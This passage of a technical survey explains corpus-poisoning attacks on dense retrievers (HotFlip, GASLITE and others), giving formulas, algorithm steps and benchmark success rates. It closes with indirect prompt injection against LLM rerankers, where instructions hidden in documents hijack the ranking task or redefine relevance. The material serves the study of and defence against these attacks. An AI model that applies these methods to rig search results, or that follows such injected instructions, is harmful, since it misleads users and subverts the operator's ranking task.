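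Passages optimized on another model will probably fail against a closed commercial system if the attacker knows nothing about its model and can't query it. An attacker who can query the system can try training a model to imitate its rankings, which takes thousands of queries. *Order-Disorder*, MCARA and SentAttack all succeeded against research models that ranked by text alone, using training queries of the same kind as the test queries. A commercial engine also weighs signals such as links, which would make its rankings harder to copy from text.

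Keeping the model's name secret offers limited protection if the model is openly available or sold through an API. The failure rate in direct transfer applies only when the attacker's model differs from the target. An attacker who guesses the model correctly can mount a white-box attack, or at least query the model through its API. An attacker can also cover several guesses by planting a separate set of passages for each popular model. Covering all eight retrievers in Li and colleagues' test would take 400 passages.

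## Optimizing a passage to sit close to many queries

Most of the attacks described so far raise one document for one query. An attacker who plants new passages in a collection can target many queries at once by making a passage's vector a hub, a point unusually close to many query vectors. Such a passage can appear in results even for queries first typed after the attacker wrote it.

### Turning many queries into one target

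Suppose the attacker has a sample of queries $Q$ and wants one passage $p$ to reach the top ten for as many of them as possible. If $\tau_q$ is the score of the tenth-best genuine passage for query $q$, the goal is

$$\max_{p}\;\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[e_q\cdot e_p>\tau_q\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for each query on which the planted passage beats that score. An attacker who can't read the collection doesn't know $\tau_q$, and the count, like a rank, changes in jumps. Attackers therefore maximize the average similarity instead, and the dot product makes this much simpler than it looks:

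$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}e_q\cdot e_p=\Big(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}e_q\Big)\cdot e_p=\bar e\cdot e_p$$

Being close to the queries on average is the same as being close to their mean embedding $\bar e$, which the attacker computes once. This also works for cosine similarity if the attacker first scales every vector to length 1.

For example, two questions about cooked rice might have the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), and a passage might have the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The passage scores 0.96 on the first question and 0 on the second, an average of 0.48. The mean of the two question embeddings is (0, 0.8), and its dot product with the passage embedding is also 0.48.

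The average is an imperfect substitute for the count, because raising a score that is already high enough increases the average but not the count. But the two rose together when Ben-Tov and Sharif optimized passages for single topics.

### The HotFlip step

The attacker now knows where the passage's vector should be, but still needs a text that the encoder will map there. Trying every text is infeasible because there are about $10^{135}$ possible 30-token passages (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024, *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*). HotFlip, the method behind Wang and colleagues' triggers, uses gradients to narrow the search.

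Let $s$ be the passage's score, $\bar e\cdot e_p$, and let $x_i$ be the input vector of its $i$-th token. For a small change $\delta$ to that vector, calculus gives

$$s(x_i+\delta)\approx s(x_i)+\delta\cdot\nabla_{x_i}s$$

Swapping the token for one with vector $v$ makes $\delta=v-x_i$, so the estimate is $(v-x_i)\cdot\nabla_{x_i}s$, as in the trigger search. The term $x_i\cdot\nabla_{x_i}s$ is the same for every candidate, so a single gradient is enough to rank the whole vocabulary by $v\cdot\nabla_{x_i}s$.

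A two-dimensional example shows how well this works. Suppose a toy encoder adds up its tokens' vectors and scales the sum to length 1. The rice-cooker shop's passage has two tokens, "warranty" at (3, 1) and "rice" at (1, 2). They add up to (4, 3), which has length 5, so the passage's embedding is (0.8, 0.6) and its score is 0.48, as before. The gradient for either token is

$$\nabla s=\frac{\bar e-s\,e_p}{5}=\frac{(0,\,0.8)-0.48\,(0.8,\,0.6)}{5}=(-0.077,\;0.102)$$

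The table shows three possible replacements for "warranty", with invented vectors.

| Replacement | Vector | Change from "warranty" | Estimated gain | Actual gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cooked | (0, 2) | (−3, 1) | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| microwave | (3, 5) | (0, 4) | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| delivery | (4, 1) | (1, 0) | −0.08 | −0.07 |

The estimate correctly rules out "delivery" but ranks "microwave" above "cooked", even though "cooked" is better. This happens because the gradient only describes the slope at the starting point, and swapping a token moves far from that point. HotFlip therefore uses the estimate to draw up a shortlist, runs the encoder on each shortlisted version and keeps the best one if it improves the score. Real encoders need this check too. When Su and colleagues compared estimated and true gains, the swap with the highest estimated gain was the best one only 9% of the time,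 though the best swap was among the top ten estimates 58% of the time.

### Dividing the queries among several passages

Aiming a passage at the mean of the query embeddings can fail badly when the queries form separate groups. Suppose half the queries have the embedding (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), and a passage needs a cosine of 0.8 with a query to reach its top ten. A passage aimed at the mean has a cosine of 0.71 with every query, so it reaches the top ten for none of them. Two passages, one aimed at each group, would put a passage in the top ten for every query.

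An attacker with a budget of $B$ passages usually splits the queries with k-means clustering. This algorithm starts with $B$ centers, assigns each query to the nearest one, moves each center to the mean of its queries, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The attacker then writes one passage for each group. For vectors of length 1,

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2=2-2\,a\cdot b$$

so by keeping distances within each group small, k-means also keeps the queries in a group similar to one another.

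Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best set of passages is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. K-means doesn't guarantee the best split, but it generally did best among the several clustering methods and greedy algorithms they compared. One greedy method beat it by about half a percentage point on some models when the budget was small, but an attacker using that method needs to know the scores of passages in the collection.

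### The founding result and its reproduction

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, combined these steps into the attack that most later work builds on. They began each planted passage with a random 50-token text from the collection and ran 5,000 HotFlip steps, each at a random position. They then measured appeared@20 on unseen test queries.

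A single planted passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of Natural Questions (NQ) queries, in a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, when the retriever was Contriever, which is trained without labelled queries. DPR and ANCE, which were trained on labelled data, were much harder to fool with a few passages. With 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, every retriever was fooled on at least half of the queries.

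Fifty passages built from NQ queries also worked on other collections, reaching Contriever's top 20 for 94.1% of the finance questions in FiQA and 69.6% of the queries in ArguAna, which are whole arguments. But Zhong and colleagues ran this test only on Contriever, by far the most vulnerable model they attacked. They also forced each passage to open with a conspiracy-theory slogan. Ten such passages reached the top 20 for 59.6% of NQ queries, compared with 98.1% for ten unconstrained ones. Against BM25, the same kind of optimization produced passages that repeated one common word and never reached the top 20.

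Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the original code and wrote a faster version. The original computes a gradient for every query in a batch and took about four hours per passage on one GPU. The faster version uses the batch's mean embedding and took 15 minutes. The table gives top-20 success rates on NQ for 1, 10 and 50 planted passages.

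| Retriever | Published in 2023 (%) | Original code rerun (%) | Mean-embedding version (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | 84.2 / 98.1 / 99.4 | 80.1 / 97.2 / 99.2 | 73.1 / 96.9 / 99.4 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5 / 52.5 / 80.9 | 48.4 / 84.0 / 96.0 | 44.6 / 82.5 / 95.4 |
| DPR, trained on NQ | 0.0 / 3.8 / 18.8 | 0.0 / 1.3 / 7.0 | 0.0 / 2.9 / 12.0 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0 / 10.6 / 28.3 | 0.0 / 7.0 / 24.4 | 0.0 / 11.3 / 31.5 |
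| ANCE | 1.0 / 14.7 / 34.3 | 1.0 / 14.3 / 34.5 | 1.9 / 22.2 / 43.4 |

The shortcut did not reduce effectiveness overall. The two objectives are equal for a given batch of queries, so the differences between the last two columns must come from random starting passages, query sampling and other implementation details.

The one serious discrepancy is in the results for the fine-tuned Contriever, where a single passage succeeded on 48.4% of queries instead of the published 0.5%. Li and colleagues suspect a typo and got no reply when they asked. A single typo can't explain all the differences, because all six of this model's rates on NQ and MS MARCO were higher in the rerun, including 95.3% instead of 34.9% with 50 passages on MS MARCO. The single-run rates on MS MARCO are all multiples of 1/43, which suggests that they come from only 43 test queries, so the NQ results are more reliable.

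Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows no queries. They clustered the collection's passages and optimized planted passages toward the mean embedding of passages from each cluster. On both versions of Contriever, planting passages equal to 0.01% of the collection was enough to reach the top 20 for more than 80% of queries on ArguAna and FiQA. For ArguAna, which has 8,674 documents, that is a single passage. The attack barely affected DPR or the newer retriever Dragon+.

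### Better searches, with and without tokens

HotFlip picks one random position at a time, so it can waste effort returning to a position where it has already failed. AGGD, a method from Su and colleagues, instead spreads the shortlist over the whole passage. For a 30-token passage and 150 candidates, it takes the five most promising tokens at each position. If none of the 150 helps, it tries the next five at each position.

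With one planted passage, AGGD raised top-20 success on ANCE from 65.7% to 80.9% on NQ and from 76.2% to 93.6% on MS MARCO. It made little difference on the original Contriever or on DPR. These rates come from a random sample of 10,000 passages, where reaching the top 20 is far easier than in the full collection. One HotFlip passage reached ANCE's top 20 for only 1% of NQ queries in the full collection, while even random token changes achieved 31% in the sample.

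Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, do away with token swaps. They first train a reconstruction model that turns a retriever's token-by-token output vectors back into text, which it does with about 99% accuracy. To imitate a real document with output vectors $e_d$, they then train a small network $\varphi$ to minimize

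$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{MSE}\big(\varphi(e_d),\,e_d\big)-\min\big(\mathcal{L}_{CE},\,\lambda\big)$$

The first term is the mean squared distance between the new vectors and the old ones. $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is large when the reconstructed text shares few tokens with the original, and the cap $\lambda$ limits how much different wording can lower the loss. The result is a nonsensical text that the retriever places close to the real document, so it tends to rank for the same queries. The attacker needs documents but no queries. To poison a whole collection, they cluster its documents and imitate the one nearest to each cluster's center.

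The continuous method matches HotFlip only by looser measures, although Li, Lupart and colleagues describe the two as comparable in effectiveness. When each attack imitated the top result for a TREC 2019 query on the retriever SimLM, the continuous method's text reached the top 50 for 79.1% of queries and HotFlip's for 76.7%. HotFlip's text reached the top ten for 68.2% of queries, compared with 43.4% for the continuous method, and HotFlip also led on the other five test sets. The continuous method is clearly faster, taking about two minutes per document instead of eight and a half, and its text has a much lower average perplexity, at 189 instead of 6,033. Its text has no room for a message, so the method is better suited to spoiling search results than to promoting a product.

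### GASLITE

Ben-Tov and Sharif designed GASLITE to measure how badly retrievers fail against a strong attacker with full access to the model. The attacker's message stays fixed, and the algorithm optimizes a 100-token trigger after it in five steps:

1. Compute the mean embedding of the sample queries.
2. Start with an ordinary text, which the language model GPT-2 writes as a continuation of the message.
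3. Make 50 copies of the trigger, change one random token in each, and average the gradients over all the copies.
4. Choose 20 random positions. At each one in turn, use the averaged gradient to shortlist 128 tokens, measure the exact similarity each would give, and keep the best.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until 100 rounds are complete.

The averaging in step 3 makes the straight-line estimate depend less on one starting point. Changing up to 20 tokens per round makes more use of each set of gradients. Even so, one passage can take 5,000 gradient computations and about 256,000 similarity checks.

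GASLITE also fixes a problem that weakened earlier attacks. An optimizer works on tokens, but an attacker publishes text, which the retriever may split into different tokens. For example, "reh" and "eat", which the optimizer chose separately, could become the single token "reheat". GASLITE discards any candidate whose tokens change when converted to text and back. In a test with one passage about Harry Potter on the retriever E5, dropping this check lowered the share of sample queries for which the passage ranked in the top ten from 84.6% to 74.4%. Dropping the gradient averaging lowered it to 71.2%.

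GASLITE was tested on nine retrievers, using the full MS MARCO collection of 8.8 million passages and the three levels of query knowledge defined earlier. In the easiest case, where the attacker knows the exact query, a single passage optimized for that query ranked first in every test on every retriever. By comparison, just adding the query to the attacker's message ranked it first for 6% to 84% of queries, depending on the retriever.

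The middle case used eight concepts, including vaccines, mortgages, Boston and golf, each with its own negative message. Half of each concept's queries were held back for testing. In the hardest case, the attacker had a sample of 25,000 queries on all subjects, and the test used about 7,000 others. The table shows appeared@10 on the unseen queries.

| Retriever | One passage, one concept (%) | Ten passages, one concept (%) | 100 passages, any subject (%) |
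| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | 99.9 | 100.0 | 93.6 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 99.2 | 99.9 | 53.9 |
| Arctic | 51.4 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| E5 | 42.6 | 70.4 | 9.5 |
| ANCE | 29.2 | 61.0 | 12.9 |
| MPNet, question-answering version | 24.7 | 55.6 | 5.7 |
| GTR-T5 | 17.0 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| MiniLM | 12.4 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| MPNet, general version | 5.0 | 26.5 | 0.5 |

Ten passages were enough to reach the top ten for more than half of the queries about a given concept on six of the nine retrievers. When queries could be about any subject, 100 passages did so for between 5% and 20% of queries on four retrievers and less than 5% on three. The two Contriever models were more vulnerable, partly because of features of their embedding spaces. Much of the early research used Contriever as its main target, which made dense retrieval look easier to poison than it usually is.

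Top-ten figures may understate the danger in a two-stage system. With ten passages per concept, at least one planted passage reached the top 100 for nearly every query on all nine retrievers. A reranker would then have to reject it, and Ben-Tov and Sharif didn't test whether one would. The standard version of the attack is easy to filter because its triggers contain gibberish, but more fluent variants kept most of their success.

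GASLITE also worked against larger and newer retrievers. Its passages reached the top ten for every known query on three more models, including Qwen3-Embedding (0.6 billion parameters) and Stella (1.5 billion). On unseen queries about a concept, Stella was slightly more robust than the average of the original nine models, and the other two were about as vulnerable as that average.

### An invented phone brand

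To simulate a marketing campaign, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and wrote an advertisement calling it the best phone available and boasting that it deletes the owner's photos and sets alarms for 3 a.m. They used a language model to generate 150 questions a phone buyer might ask. They also added 200 competing passages promoting real brands to the MS MARCO collection, some of which directly answered such questions.

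Ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached E5's top ten. After GASLITE added triggers to them, the brand appeared in the top ten for 76.2% of the held-out questions. The iPhone, which had keywords in about 115,000 passages in the collection, fell from 77.5% before the attack to 75.0%, and Google's Pixel fell from 68.8% to 65.0%.

The test conditions somewhat favoured the attacker. E5 is one of the more vulnerable retrievers, and the same language model wrote the questions used to build the triggers and those used to test them, so the two sets probably resembled each other more than real shoppers' questions would. Most of the 115,000 iPhone passages also weren't written to rank highly in these searches. Still, an advertisement that was useless on its own became about as visible as a famous brand, and the attacker needed no real search logs. In a separate test, the Harry Potter passages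 from the main experiment also misled a chat application that searches documents.

### Why a narrow topic is easier than a broad one

The mean embedding shows why the attack gets harder as the queries become more varied. If all $n$ query vectors and the passage vector have length 1, the best possible passage points in the same direction as the mean, and its average similarity to the queries equals the mean's length:

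$$\max_{\lVert e_p\rVert=1}\bar e\cdot e_p=\lVert\bar e\rVert=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}e_{q_i}\cdot e_{q_j}}$$

The term under the square root is the average similarity between pairs of queries, including each query's similarity of 1 with itself. The two rice questions in the first example have a similarity of 0.28, so the average over all four pairings is 0.64 and the best possible passage has an average similarity of 0.8 to them. For a single query, the limit is 1. For a large set of queries with an average similarity of 0.16, no passage can average more than 0.4.

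A passage can reach the top ten for some queries without doing well on average, but it must outrank the genuine passages that answer each of those queries. Queries about one concept point in similar directions, so a passage near their mean can compete on many of them. The mean of queries about cooking, tax and football is not especially close to any of them. More passages help because k-means can divide the queries into narrower groups, each with a higher limit on how close one passage can be to its queries, but a wide range of subjects needs many more groups.

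To test how much of the difficulty comes from this limit, Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated a perfect optimizer by placing passage vectors exactly at the cluster centers, without looking for text that would produce them. On the concept queries with ten passages, GASLITE achieved most of the simulated attack's success on every retriever, so a better text optimizer would gain fairly little there. For arbitrary queries, the simulated success kept rising as the budget grew to 1,000 passages, only about 0.01% of the collection.

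The limit is strict only for cosine similarity. With a dot product, an attacker can also lengthen the passage's vector, which raises its score on every query with which it already has a positive dot product.

Few attackers need to reach everyone. The rice-cooker shop only needs to reach people who ask about rice, and a disinformation campaign is usually about a particular person or event. At the average rates in the table, 100 passages on E5 would reach 9.5% of all searches, or about 70% of searches on each of ten chosen topics.

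## Why some dense retrievers are easier to poison than others

Ten GASLITE passages about one concept reached the top ten for every unseen query on Contriever, but for only 26.5% of them on the general version of MPNet. Both retrievers have about 110 million parameters and produce 768-dimensional vectors, so size can't explain the gap. Ben-Tov and Sharif link such differences to how a model scores similarity, how it spreads its vectors through the embedding space, and how varied the targeted queries are. They present these links as correlations and leave causes to later work.

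### Long vectors

A dot product is the product of two lengths and a cosine:

$$e_q\cdot e_p=\lVert e_q\rVert\,\lVert e_p\rVert\cos\theta$$

A dot-product retriever ranks passages by the length of their embedding times its cosine with the query embedding, because the query embedding's length is the same for every passage. Suppose three queries about rice, tax and football have the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

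| Passage | Vector | Length | Dot product with the three queries | Cosine with the three queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine answer about rice | (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.99 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.90, 0.30, 0.30 |
| Planted passage, ordinary length | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 1.04 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |
| Planted passage, double length | (1.2, 1.2, 1.2) | 2.08 | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |

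With dot-product scoring, the planted passage outranks the genuine answer about rice because its vector is longer, and it would outrank equally good answers about tax and football. Cosine similarity divides by vector length, so doubling the length of the vector doesn't raise the score.

An attacker can't set a passage's vector directly, so they have to find text that the encoder maps to a long vector. This is possible on Contriever. In one of Ben-Tov and Sharif's examples, the query asks for the name of a film cowboy's horse. On the version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, the best genuine passage scores 1.97, the query scores 2.36 with itself, and the planted passage scores 4.29. The planted passage's vector must therefore have a length of at least 2.8, while the longest vectors of genuine passages have a length of about 2. E5 uses cosine similarity, so no text can score above 1. On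 E5, the planted passage scores 0.98 and the best genuine passage scores 0.91.

The best evidence that vector length causes much of this vulnerability is a test in which Ben-Tov and Sharif restricted it. They removed planted passages whose vectors were longer than any genuine passage's, and changed the attack to penalize long vectors. On the fine-tuned Contriever, ten planted passages then reached the top ten for 9.6% of concept queries, compared with 99.9% for the unrestricted attack. Some of that drop may have occurred because the penalty made effective passages harder to find.

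Dot-product scoring doesn't always lead to such high success rates. Zhong and colleagues' five main targets all used it, but success with 50 adversarial passages on Natural Questions ranged from 18.8% to 99.4%. Li and colleagues got 7.0% to 99.2% when they reran the original code. ANCE ends in a normalization layer, which probably keeps its vectors at nearly the same length. On ANCE, an unrelated text scores about 698 with a query, and a GASLITE passage scores only 3% more.

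In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests with ten passages per concept, attack success averaged 79% on the four dot-product models and 52% on the five cosine models. Without the two Contrievers, the dot-product average falls to 58%, and two of the cosine models, Arctic and E5, were more vulnerable than either remaining dot-product model. The two versions of MPNet are a closer comparison because they share a pretrained network. The dot-product version was about twice as vulnerable (55.6% against 26.5%), but they also differ in how they turn a text into one vector.

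### Crowded embedding spaces

Cosine models also differ widely in how easily they are poisoned, and vector length can't be the reason because cosine ignores it. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.04 for 768 dimensions. Many models instead crowd texts into a narrow range of directions, which is called anisotropy. On E5, an unrelated statement has an average cosine of 0.69 with a search query.

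It isn't obvious that crowding should help an attacker, because it raises the scores of genuine passages too. A toy model shows why it can. Suppose each vector has one part that all texts share and another that reflects its topic, and two unrelated texts have a cosine of $a$. A planted passage made only of the shared part has a cosine of $\sqrt{a}$ with every query. If the topic parts of a query and a genuine passage have a cosine of $m$, that passage scores

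$$a+(1-a)\,m$$

In an evenly spread space with $a=0.01$, a genuine passage with $m=0.4$ scores 0.41 and the planted passage scores 0.10. In a crowded space with $a=0.7$, the genuine passage scores 0.82 and the planted passage 0.84, so the planted passage ranks higher even though it is about no particular topic. In general, the planted passage ranks higher when $m$ is below $\sqrt{a}/(1+\sqrt{a})$, which is 0.09 in the first space and 0.46 in the second.

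The part that all genuine passage embeddings share adds the same amount to each passage's score, so it doesn't change their order. A model whose embeddings are crowded together can therefore still do well on ordinary search benchmarks.

The results in the table test this idea in Ben-Tov and Sharif's hardest setting, with 100 planted passages and queries on any subject. The last three columns give the percentage of unseen MS MARCO queries for which a planted passage ranked in the top ten. As before, the simulated attack places vectors without any text.

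| Retriever | Scoring | Query's cosine with unrelated text | HotFlip | GASLITE | Simulated perfect attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | Dot product | – | 4.4 | 93.6 | 96.1 |
| Arctic | Cosine | 0.17 | 2.1 | 18.6 | 81.1 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | Dot product | – | 2.3 | 53.9 | 62.0 |
| E5 | Cosine | 0.69 | 1.4 | 9.5 | 47.1 |
| ANCE | Dot product | – | 5.1 | 12.9 | 39.0 |
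| MPNet, question-answering version | Dot product | – | 1.2 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 0.40 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| MPNet, general version | Cosine | 0.00 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Even the simulated attack almost always fails on MiniLM and the general MPNet, the two least crowded cosine models. This attack doesn't depend on how hard it is to find the right text, so the two models' robustness to broad attacks must come largely from where their vectors lie. Arctic doesn't fit the pattern, because it is much less crowded than E5 by this measure but more vulnerable. This may be because the measure compares queries with passages, while the attack's limit depends on how similar the queries are to one another.

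The simulation capped the vectors for dot-product models at a length that only 1% of genuine passage vectors exceed. Both Contrievers were still very vulnerable, so unusual length isn't their only weakness. Training data may matter too. Of the nine models, only the original Contriever wasn't trained on MS MARCO, and Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that unfamiliar queries make a retriever easier to attack. The fine-tuned Contriever has the same architecture and scoring, yet GASLITE's success on it was about 40 percentage points lower.

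The link between anisotropy and vulnerability remains tentative because it rests on only five cosine models. *MemPoison* (2026), a study of attacks on the stored memories of AI agents, also finds that models with more crowded embeddings tend to be easier to attack, but it tested some of the same models.

### Eight retrievers under the same attack

Li and colleagues (2026) also tested planted passages on the retriever they were written for. They ran the mean-embedding version of HotFlip on each of their eight retrievers, six of them built on large language models, and planted 10 or 50 passages. They measured the percentage of unseen queries for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20. Each cell gives this percentage for 10 and then 50 passages, averaged over five runs. The third dataset, HotpotQA, has questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

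| Retriever | Parameters | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | 110 million | 78.8 / 94.8 | 49.0 / 89.3 | 94.4 / 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 561 million | 6.3 / 21.2 | 0.6 / 6.1 | 22.7 / 55.0 |
| Linq | 7 billion | 4.5 / 14.8 | 0.0 / 0.7 | 15.6 / 43.8 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 1.3 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 11.0 |
| GTE | 7 billion | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
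| DIVER, tuned for reasoning | 4 billion | 10.6 / 20.7 | 5.6 / 8.4 | 3.7 / 13.5 |
| ReasonEmbed, tuned for reasoning | 8 billion | 5.4 / 11.9 | 5.4 / 10.1 | 8.7 / 24.1 |
| ReasonIR, tuned for reasoning | 8 billion | 0.8 / 3.8 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.7 |

Contriever is far more vulnerable than the rest. It is also the oldest and smallest model and the only one that uses dot products, so this comparison can't separate those explanations. Vulnerability also depends heavily on the dataset. With 50 passages, Linq looks almost immune on MS MARCO but fails on 43.8% of HotpotQA questions.

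Tuning a retriever for queries that require reasoning has no consistent effect on its vulnerability to poisoning. ReasonIR is the second most robust model in the table, but ReasonEmbed, built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, is more vulnerable than the Qwen3 retriever of the same size on all three datasets.

### Looking for a cause

Li and colleagues also tested whether the geometry of a model's embeddings predicts its vulnerability. For each model except Contriever, which they left out because of the effect of vector length, they computed the average cosine between 100,000 random pairs of documents. On MS MARCO, this average correlated with attack success ($r=0.91$). The correlation mostly reflects a difference between two groups, because it is based on only seven models, four with success rates below 1% and three with rates between 6% and 10%. They report no significant correlation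 with poisoning on the other two datasets.

Another measure of geometry, how evenly a model uses its dimensions, did not correlate significantly with poisoning on any dataset. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, models that used their dimensions more evenly tended to be somewhat more vulnerable, the opposite of what one might expect.

To get closer to a cause, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a penalty on similar document vectors. On the finance dataset FiQA, this lowered the average cosine from 0.80 to 0.14 and left search quality unchanged, as expected from the toy model. The retrained model didn't handle misspelled or reworded queries consistently better. They didn't attack it with planted passages, so the experiment doesn't show whether spreading out the vectors protects against poisoning.

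The evidence on model size is a little stronger, because the Qwen3 retriever comes in three sizes. On HotpotQA, attacks with 50 passages succeeded on 25.1% of questions against the 0.6-billion-parameter version and 11.0% against the 8-billion one. The trend was the same on MS MARCO, but on Natural Questions the 4-billion version was slightly more robust than the largest. Size is a poor predictor of robustness across model families, though. The 8-billion-parameter ReasonEmbed did about as badly on HotpotQA as the smallest Qwen3.

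Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, looked for a more exact rule. They trained BERT retrievers with between 0.5 million and about 80 million parameters and attacked them with synonym substitutions like PRADA's. They then tried to fit the model's error $L$ to a power law,

$$L=\left(\frac{M}{N}\right)^{\mu}+\delta$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $M$ and $\mu$ are fitted constants, and $\delta$ is error that no increase in size removes. A similar formula covers the amount of training data.

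With ordinary training, robustness to these attacks varied too erratically for the formula to fit, but the formula fitted well once the researchers included attacked documents in the training. They conclude, mainly from tests on unfamiliar kinds of search, that robustness depends more on the amount of data, and search quality more on model size. For the synonym attacks, however, the fitted exponent was larger for model size (1.14) than for data (0.80), which if anything suggests the opposite for robustness. The tests also used small models and edits to existing documents, so they provide little evidence about planting passages against a retriever with billions of parameters.

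### When a weak attack makes a model look robust

Li and colleagues' low success rates on Qwen3 seem to conflict with GASLITE's results. On the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 retriever, Ben-Tov and Sharif used GASLITE to get a planted passage into the top ten for every query they knew in advance. But this test was easy, since a passage made by just adding the query to the attacker's message also reached the top ten every time, and ranked first slightly more often than GASLITE's passage did (98% against 96%).

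GASLITE's success on this model fell to 43.0% when it used ten passages to target unseen queries about a concept. Li and colleagues' attack had to cover queries on any subject, which GASLITE's results on other retrievers showed is even harder. Their main test also used the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which was less vulnerable than the small version on HotpotQA and MS MARCO.

How vulnerable a retriever appears also depends on the optimizer used to attack it. In the table of Ben-Tov and Sharif's results, all nine retrievers look fairly safe against HotFlip, which does slightly better on ANCE than on Contriever. GASLITE succeeds on 12.9% of queries with ANCE and 93.6% with Contriever. Testing only with HotFlip would have hidden most of the danger and picked the wrong model as the most vulnerable. HotFlip does poorly there partly because its tokens often change when the attacker publishes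 them as text. Neither study ran GASLITE on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, so it is unknown how much of that model's apparent robustness would hold up against a stronger attack.

The same doubt applies to the 7-billion-parameter GTE model, which had a zero success rate in all 30 of Li and colleagues' runs. Its developers haven't published its training details. It reads text in both directions, unlike most retrievers built on large language models, but converting a small Qwen3 model to do the same brought no consistent improvement on altered queries. The zero could mean that no short text is close to many queries in GTE's embedding space, or that such texts exist but HotFlip's gradients are a poor guide to them. GASLITE reached the top ten for 53.5% of concept queries on a different GTE retriever, built on the encoder ModernBERT. Running GASLITE on the 7-billion-parameter model, starting with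 single known queries, would help show which explanation is right.

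## Instructions hidden in documents read by LLM rerankers

A cross-encoder only scores documents, so an attacker has to find text that raises the score. An LLM reranker also follows written instructions, which it receives in the same prompt as the documents. If the rice-cooker shop ends its product page with an instruction for AI systems to rank the page first, the model may treat that instruction as part of its task. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

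The layout of the prompt makes the confusion more likely. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), a study of whether such attacks survive a full retrieval pipeline, includes the prompt of the listwise reranker RankGPT. In this prompt, the user supplies the passages one message at a time and then asks for a ranking. The documents therefore appear in the same role as the operator's instruction, and the model can distinguish them only by wording and position.

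### Replacing the task or the criterion

*The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that add a distinctive marker and a few lines of instructions to a passage. Neither attack needs gradients, a surrogate model or optimization.

In decision objective hijacking, text added to a document instructs the model to report which passage contains a particular marker instead of judging relevance. The attacker has to know the ranker's answer format, such as a choice between two letters.

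Decision criteria hijacking keeps the task but redefines relevance, so the marked passage counts as the most relevant regardless of its content. The model still answers in its usual format, so the same injected text can work in pairwise, setwise and listwise prompts. Qian and colleagues consider this the more practical threat.

They say the model is vulnerable because it doesn't reliably separate document text from instructions, and doesn't reliably prioritize the operator's instructions when instructions conflict. Their experiments don't show which weakness matters more.

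### How often the attacks work

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated these tests and extended them to more models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, plus GPT-4.1-mini, whose size is not public. For each setting, they used up to 4,096 comparisons of two or four passages. They ran each comparison without an attack, then added the instructions to a passage the model had not picked as most relevant. The attack succeeded if the model now picked that passage or, in listwise ranking, put it first.

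The table gives success rates in percent on the TREC 2019 queries for instructions placed at the end of the passage. It leaves out task replacement in listwise ranking because the original attack text for that case contained an error.

| Model | Pairwise, task replaced | Pairwise, criterion redefined | Setwise, task replaced | Setwise, criterion redefined | Listwise, criterion redefined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
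| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4.4 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 5.3 | – |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 99.9 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 36.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 (1.7B) | 99.6 | 3.3 | 73.0 | 70.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 95.7 | 8.0 | 87.2 | 83.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 95.9 | 95.4 | 90.0 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 15.6 | 3.9 | 8.2 | 0.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 61.2 | 38.2 | 56.0 | 39.0 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 99.1 | 70.9 | 94.9 | 90.5 | 99.4 |
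| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

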